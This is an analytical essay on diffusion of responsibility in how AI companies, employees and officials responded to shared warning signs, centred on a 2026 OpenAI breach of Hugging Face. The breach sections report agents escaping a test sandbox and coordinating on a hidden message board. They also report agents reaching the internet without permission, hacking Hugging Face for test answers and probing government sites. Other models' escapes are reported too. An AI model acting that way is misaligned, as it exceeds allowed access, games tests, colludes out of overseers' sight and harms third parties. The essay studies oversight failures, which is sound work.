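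An outside observer who saw people act less often in larger groups might call it a bystander effect. Acting less often is not always a mistake, but it is one if the action is worth taking and the group as a whole becomes too unlikely to take it.

Under Bostrom and colleagues' principle of conformity, people in such situations should act alone less often, until the group no longer acts too much. They could pool their information, correct their estimates as above, or defer to a vote or to one chosen person. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA until they could discuss the dangers together. The moratorium lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines.

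One objection is that the principle would silence people who are right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, and most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote could include outsiders, and that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones. They also concede that the principle could make things worse where other forces already discourage people from acting alone. The bystander effect and fear of an employer are both forces of this kind.

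*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on Bostrom and colleagues' concession that history does not clearly favor conformity. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* makes the narrower point that the curse doesn't affect every kind of agent, which agrees with Bostrom and colleagues' result about people who correct their estimates.

### When to expect too little action or too much

The curse is most likely when the actor would lose little by acting compared with what everyone else would lose from a mistake. Observers are more likely to do too little when the actor would bear most of the losses. They may therefore be too ready to respond to the deceptive behavior in some ways and too reluctant to respond in others.

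| Response | Can one observer do it? | Result of a false alarm | Likelier error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential report to an authority | Yes | Officials lose time, and the reporter loses some credibility | Nobody reports |
| Public warning | Yes | The warner loses credibility, and others may take costly precautions | Either |
| Publishing a method that makes models deceive people | Yes | Nobody can take the method back | Someone publishes too soon |
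| Pause by all four companies | No | Every company loses time | One company refuses |

A pause that needs every company's agreement can fail because any one company can block it, which Bostrom and colleagues call spoiling. The least worried company therefore decides whether the pause happens. If each of the four companies independently has an 80 percent chance of agreeing, all four will agree only about 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴), even if the danger is real.

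Public warnings are the hardest to classify. Researchers may hesitate to warn about AI because doing so can damage their careers. But if hundreds of researchers see a doubtful result and a few enjoy attention, somebody will probably announce it too early. The public could then hear many weak warnings from the boldest observers and very little from the careful ones. A confidential channel would help with both errors by making it less risky for cautious researchers to speak and letting someone check a claim before it spreads.

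### From people to organizations

Nearly all of the experiments tested individuals, so their results may not apply to companies. Stephen Linstead, of the York Management School, observed that researchers had studied bystanders in schools and in health and social care, but had hardly applied the psychology to organizations in general. The studies of employees who keep open secrets have filled some of that gap, but they concern individuals inside organizations. The car recalls are more relevant because the companies themselves decided when to act.

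Writers who apply diffusion of responsibility to larger bodies often rely on analogy or mean something different. An article on LSE Blogs attributes inaction on global warming to diffusion of responsibility among more than seven billion people, which is a hypothesis rather than a measured effect. *Political Economy and the Responsibility of States* uses the same term for responsibility spread over many actors instead of resting on one, and describes this as especially likely when states act together. This claim concerns legal responsibility, and a government could be legally responsible and still feel no pressure to act, or the reverse.

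Some of these mechanisms should apply to companies better than others. *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals* (2012), a review of 25 years of experiments, concludes that groups behave more like the rational, selfish players of game theory than individuals do. Companies may therefore be more inclined than individuals to wait for someone else to take on the burden of acting. The tendencies that made people in Goeree and colleagues' experiment volunteer more often than the theory predicts, such as making mistakes or enjoying being helpful, may be weaker in a company. A company cannot feel embarrassed, but its employees can be as embarrassed as anyone, and its managers can worry about its share price.

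An organization's decision rule also matters. Sauermann (2014) had groups and individuals play a game in which players could contribute to a shared benefit. Groups that decided by majority vote contributed about as much as individuals, while groups that required unanimity contributed significantly less. A company that needs its lawyers, research managers and press office to approve every report to the government uses something like a unanimity rule.

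Unlike additional observers, each required approval lowers the chance that a report leaves the company. Suppose five testers have seen the deceptive behavior, and each independently has a 30 percent chance of telling a manager. The chance that at least one tells a manager is 83 percent. If the report then needs approval from three departments, each agreeing 80 percent of the time, the chance that it leaves the company falls to about 43 percent. Hiring five more testers would raise that figure only to about 50 percent, while removing two approvals would raise it to 67 percent.

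## How AI companies, researchers and officials have responded to warnings that several of them saw

In 2026, AI companies, their employees and government officials repeatedly saw warning signs that others had seen too. A slow response to such a sign suggests diffusion of responsibility only if the observers knew about one another, one of them could have dealt with the problem alone, and there is some evidence that they left it to somebody else. Observers may also hold back because acting is expensive, because a rival would gain, because they want to keep a secret, or because they think the sign is harmless.

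### Weaknesses in cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies write in their joint statement that they "promptly" told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026). The government had already referred to the discoveries in an announcement on December 2.

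Two companies found a problem and both reported it, but this may not be a counterexample to the bystander effect, because neither has disclosed when it learned of the other's finding. If each thought that it alone knew, the bystander experiments would predict a quick response. The companies are also withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so "promptly" could mean a day or a month, and they do not say that they found the same weaknesses.

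Reporting was also unusually easy in this case. The government was the obvious one to tell, and the companies could do so in confidence. The flaws were in mathematics that neither company had invented, so neither had to admit a mistake. A company that catches its own model deceiving its staff risks much more by reporting it.

The report alone does not protect anyone, because every organization that uses the vulnerable cryptography has to replace it in its own systems. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own deadline for doing so forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. No organization can count on another to do this work for it, so a delay would need an explanation other than diffusion of responsibility, such as expense.

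### What OpenAI's staff saw before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped an isolated environment where the company was testing how well they could exploit software flaws. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what its staff had noticed beforehand. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) adds a June alert from the company's technical report.

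| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled the July 5 incident |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to the message board | On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop |
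| July 5 | Heavy activity by the agents had knocked out an internal service | The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and testing resumed |
| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and connected them to the Hugging Face breach the next day |

About eight weeks passed between the team's observation and the decision to stop the tests. Several groups inside one company had seen parts of the same problem, and any of them could have raised it.

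For most of these weeks, though, other explanations fit better than diffusion of responsibility. On June 27, the on-call staff looked at the activity and judged that the test could continue. They failed to recognize an emergency, which is one of the five steps from seeing to acting. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board, so they can't have been relying on the team that had seen it in May.

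Diffusion of responsibility is most plausible for the team that saw the activity in May. Its members may have assumed that the security staff already knew, but that is a guess. OpenAI's remedies are some indirect evidence of diffusion. The company is writing clearer rules for when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. It would have less need for these rules if everyone had known whose job it was to act. But companies often add such rules after an accident, whatever caused it.

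OpenAI also had reasons to choose its words carefully. CyberScoop reports that 15 state attorneys general had written to demand more details, and that Alabama's had issued a subpoena two days before the report came out. Two independent firms published reports on the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). But OpenAI describes the investigation by METR and Redwood Research as covering the models' misalignment, which is a separate question from why its staff were slow.

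In June, a run continued unless somebody decided to stop it. Under one of the new rules, OpenAI expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so a responder who spends that time waiting for a colleague has failed to do the job.

Some of the agents also recognized that something was wrong. OpenAI quotes one that called the intrusion "clearly unethical" and declined to join, and says some took destructive actions to stop the transfer of private data. Another agent doubted it had permission to attack Hugging Face and paused, but went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO" on the message board. OpenAI does not describe any agent alerting a person. An agent in a supposedly sealed test may have had no obvious way to do so, which makes it hard to compare them with human bystanders.

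### Employees who warned, and employees who knew

At least two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the breach to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprinted *New York Times* article. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no new security measures.

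The executives had received the warning personally, had the authority to act on it, and cited the release schedule as their reason for going ahead. Competition and cost explain their decision better than diffusion of responsibility does. Outside security researchers told the *Times* that OpenAI had also at first disregarded their reports of other flaws. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the *Times* article, reports a company spokesman's reply that OpenAI takes every report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and acts at once on flaws that outsiders report.

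The emails do not show how many colleagues shared the concern and kept quiet. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some staff had raised security concerns internally before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. If those warnings achieved little, later employees had some reason to expect another to be futile, but there is no direct evidence that this kept anyone from speaking up.

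An earlier episode is closer to an open secret. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. Newser's *OpenAI kept mum after hacker stole its secrets* reports that executives told the staff and the board but not the public or federal law enforcement. Outsiders learned of the hack from the *New York Times* more than a year later.

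In this case, many people knew about the breach, knew that their colleagues knew, and could have called the authorities. The executives' stated reasons for not doing so were that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and that they believed he was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. They were judging how serious the breach was, but they also had an obvious interest in keeping it quiet. Some employees disagreed and worried that China or another adversary could do the same thing. It is unknown why those employees did not report the breach themselves. Each may have expected a colleague to do it, feared losing their job, or believed that the decision belonged to the executives.

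### Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach on July 21. Three days later, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies were demanding more information. Some companies turned out to have had similar trouble.

Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and disclosed three in which Claude models had got out of the test environment and reached real systems. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, attributes these escapes to wrong network settings in tests run with an outside partner. Two companies did not notice that the models had entered their systems until Anthropic told them.

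Meta disclosed a similar case in early August. One of its unreleased models had hacked another organization's system after a testing company misconfigured its internet access, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

Three escapes in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000, so staff could easily have missed them. As far as the disclosures show, Anthropic's employees had not examined those runs, so they were not ignoring a known problem.

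ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* says that OpenAI's breach "sparked similar admissions" from Anthropic and Meta. If so, one company's disclosure made others more forthcoming, whereas a bystander who sees somebody else help usually feels less need to act. The difference makes sense, because OpenAI's investigation could not show what Anthropic's Claude had done. Disclosing a breach second was probably also less embarrassing than disclosing one first, as seems to be the case for automakers that announce recalls. But the admissions could have other explanations. The companies run similar tests on models of similar ability, so the escapes may have happened around the same time, and reporters and lawmakers were by then asking every developer about them.

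In addition to its disclosure, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze the settings of some training environments and paused nonessential training.

Companies can also test one another's models for faults. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in the summer of 2025 to find problems that their own tests might have missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than its own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable to simulated abuse, The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports. The exchange covered only publicly available models. A similar exchange in 2026 would have missed the model that did most of the hacking at Hugging Face, because OpenAI used that model only internally.

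### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI cannot leave its own models' misbehavior for a rival to deal with, because no rival can stop its training runs. It has paused work several times in such cases. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company suspended access to an internal model after seeing new kinds of failure that its tests had not caught. After the Hugging Face breach, the company stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* adds that the company's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer.

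On September 20, an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network filter and reached a public chatbot on the internet. According to 北京商报, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI resumed work on October 1, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

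In the fall, the right people learned of unauthorized internet access in 18 minutes, whereas such access had gone on for weeks in the spring. This is consistent with people responding faster once they have a clear duty to respond. But OpenAI had also extended its monitoring to training runs, and its staff had just been through a scandal over the same kind of failure. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

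I doubt that better monitoring is the whole explanation, because the June 27 alert also came from a monitoring tool.

That time, the staff who investigated it let the test continue. By September, they had less reason to think an agent on the internet was harmless.

The pauses also show that a company can stop on its own despite competition. But 11 days is too short to be good evidence of whether a company would stop for months while its rivals continued.

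OpenAI took longer to disclose other incidents. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company disclosed it was reviewing several cases from the summer in which agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions. It announced the September pause hours later. OpenAI warned the agencies involved. Transluce, an outside evaluator, said separately that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack into a Department of Education website, but OpenAI had not confirmed this.

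### A letter asking for the means to slow down

A single company can stop its own run but cannot slow the whole field. On July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." By the next day, more than 1,200 had signed (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

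The signers worried that AI systems would soon do much of the work of building their successors, and that progress could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that work. In the letter, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wrote that one reason companies had not already slowed down was that each is under "intense competitive pressure" not to do so alone.

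Everyone involved could see this sign and knew that others saw it. Anthropic had publicly called for a coordinated pause mechanism on June 4. The letter may still have corrected some false impressions, since an engineer at one company could now see how many people at rival companies shared her concern.

Company leaders mostly welcomed the letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Supporting the letter required little of them, however, because it included no request for any company to slow down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also notes that the signers disagreed with one another. Peter Wildeford of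 the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signers he had spoken to did not want a pause.

Competition explains well why companies have not slowed down together. The tools the signers asked for could reassure companies willing to do so, but would not be enough to persuade a company that would gain more by racing ahead.

The federal government has not taken up the idea of a slowdown. In September, President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. In a letter that month on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers who led the writing of three state AI safety laws called on AI companies to coordinate the pace of development.

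Employees asked Washington to act, while state lawmakers asked the companies. The result could have been the same even if none of the people involved felt less responsible because of the others. Employees cannot bind their employers' rivals, the state lawmakers had already passed laws of their own, and Trump thinks fears about AI are overblown.

Companies and officials have been quicker to issue joint warnings about attackers who use AI. In June, a group of allied intelligence agencies warned that the threat to advanced systems was months away, not years, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes a similar warning that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies published in late August. Companies find it easier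 to warn about other people's attacks than about their own models, and a joint warning spares each signer the risk of being the only one to have raised the alarm if nothing happens.

### Duties to report and promises to share

The Hugging Face breach is a useful test of the reporting rules because it was serious but physically hurt nobody. California's SB 53 mostly covers incidents that have already caused physical harm. Its clause on models that deceive their developer might apply, since OpenAI was testing the models' ability to hack, not their willingness to deceive the company. Lawyers could argue over whether agents that passed one another hidden notes were deceiving OpenAI. A duty to report also does little good until somebody recognizes an incident, and the on-call staff did not recognize one on June 27.

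Starting in 2027, the law calls for annual public summaries of the reports that California receives, with the details anonymized and combined. Until then, outsiders have no official count of how many reports have been filed.

Another reason the EU's rules may have missed most of the breach is that they may not cover the model mainly responsible for it, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes. OpenAI had kept that model for internal research and never intended to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, played a smaller part by copying some private test data. A rule that covered only released models could therefore require a company to report only the smaller part of an incident.

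Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents when they signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the agreement sets no deadlines and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The agreement is less than a month old, so it is too early to judge it by its results, but Meta's absence already matters because Meta was one of the companies whose models had escaped.

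Shared alerts could help when different organizations hold different parts of the evidence. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had known since May that agents were reaching the internet. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, but OpenAI made the connection only on July 20, after its own alarm had gone off. Organizations that receive alerts therefore also need someone whose job is to check whether they match anything the organization itself has seen.

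### Why these cases cannot give a rate

Nobody can tell from these episodes how often observers stay silent, because the public learns only of the warning signs that someone reports. The public would hear of 90 signs whether several companies saw the same 100 and reported 90 of them, or saw the same 900 and reported a tenth. Similarly, if a third developer had found the weaknesses in cryptography and told nobody, readers of the joint statement would not know.

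The unreported signs that do come to light are not typical either. The public knows about the May observation and the June alert at OpenAI because a breach followed and the company investigated it. It knows about the 2023 hack because somebody talked to a newspaper. Similar signs that employees ignored, rightly or wrongly, and that led to nothing are much less likely to become known. Observers therefore look too responsible in the reports companies volunteer and too negligent in investigations and leaks, and there is no reason to expect these distortions to cancel out.

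Anthropic's review comes closest to avoiding this problem because it started with all the runs, not just those someone had reported. It gives a rate of known escapes per test. Measuring how often people who saw an escape stayed silent would also require finding out who had seen each one before the review and what they did about it.

To measure the bystander effect, investigators would also need comparable warning signs that only one person or company had seen, with dates and some record of what each observer believed about the others. Reports to a regulator could supply part of this, but they would omit the signs that nobody reported, which exist only in the companies' logs and messages and in the memories of the people who saw them.
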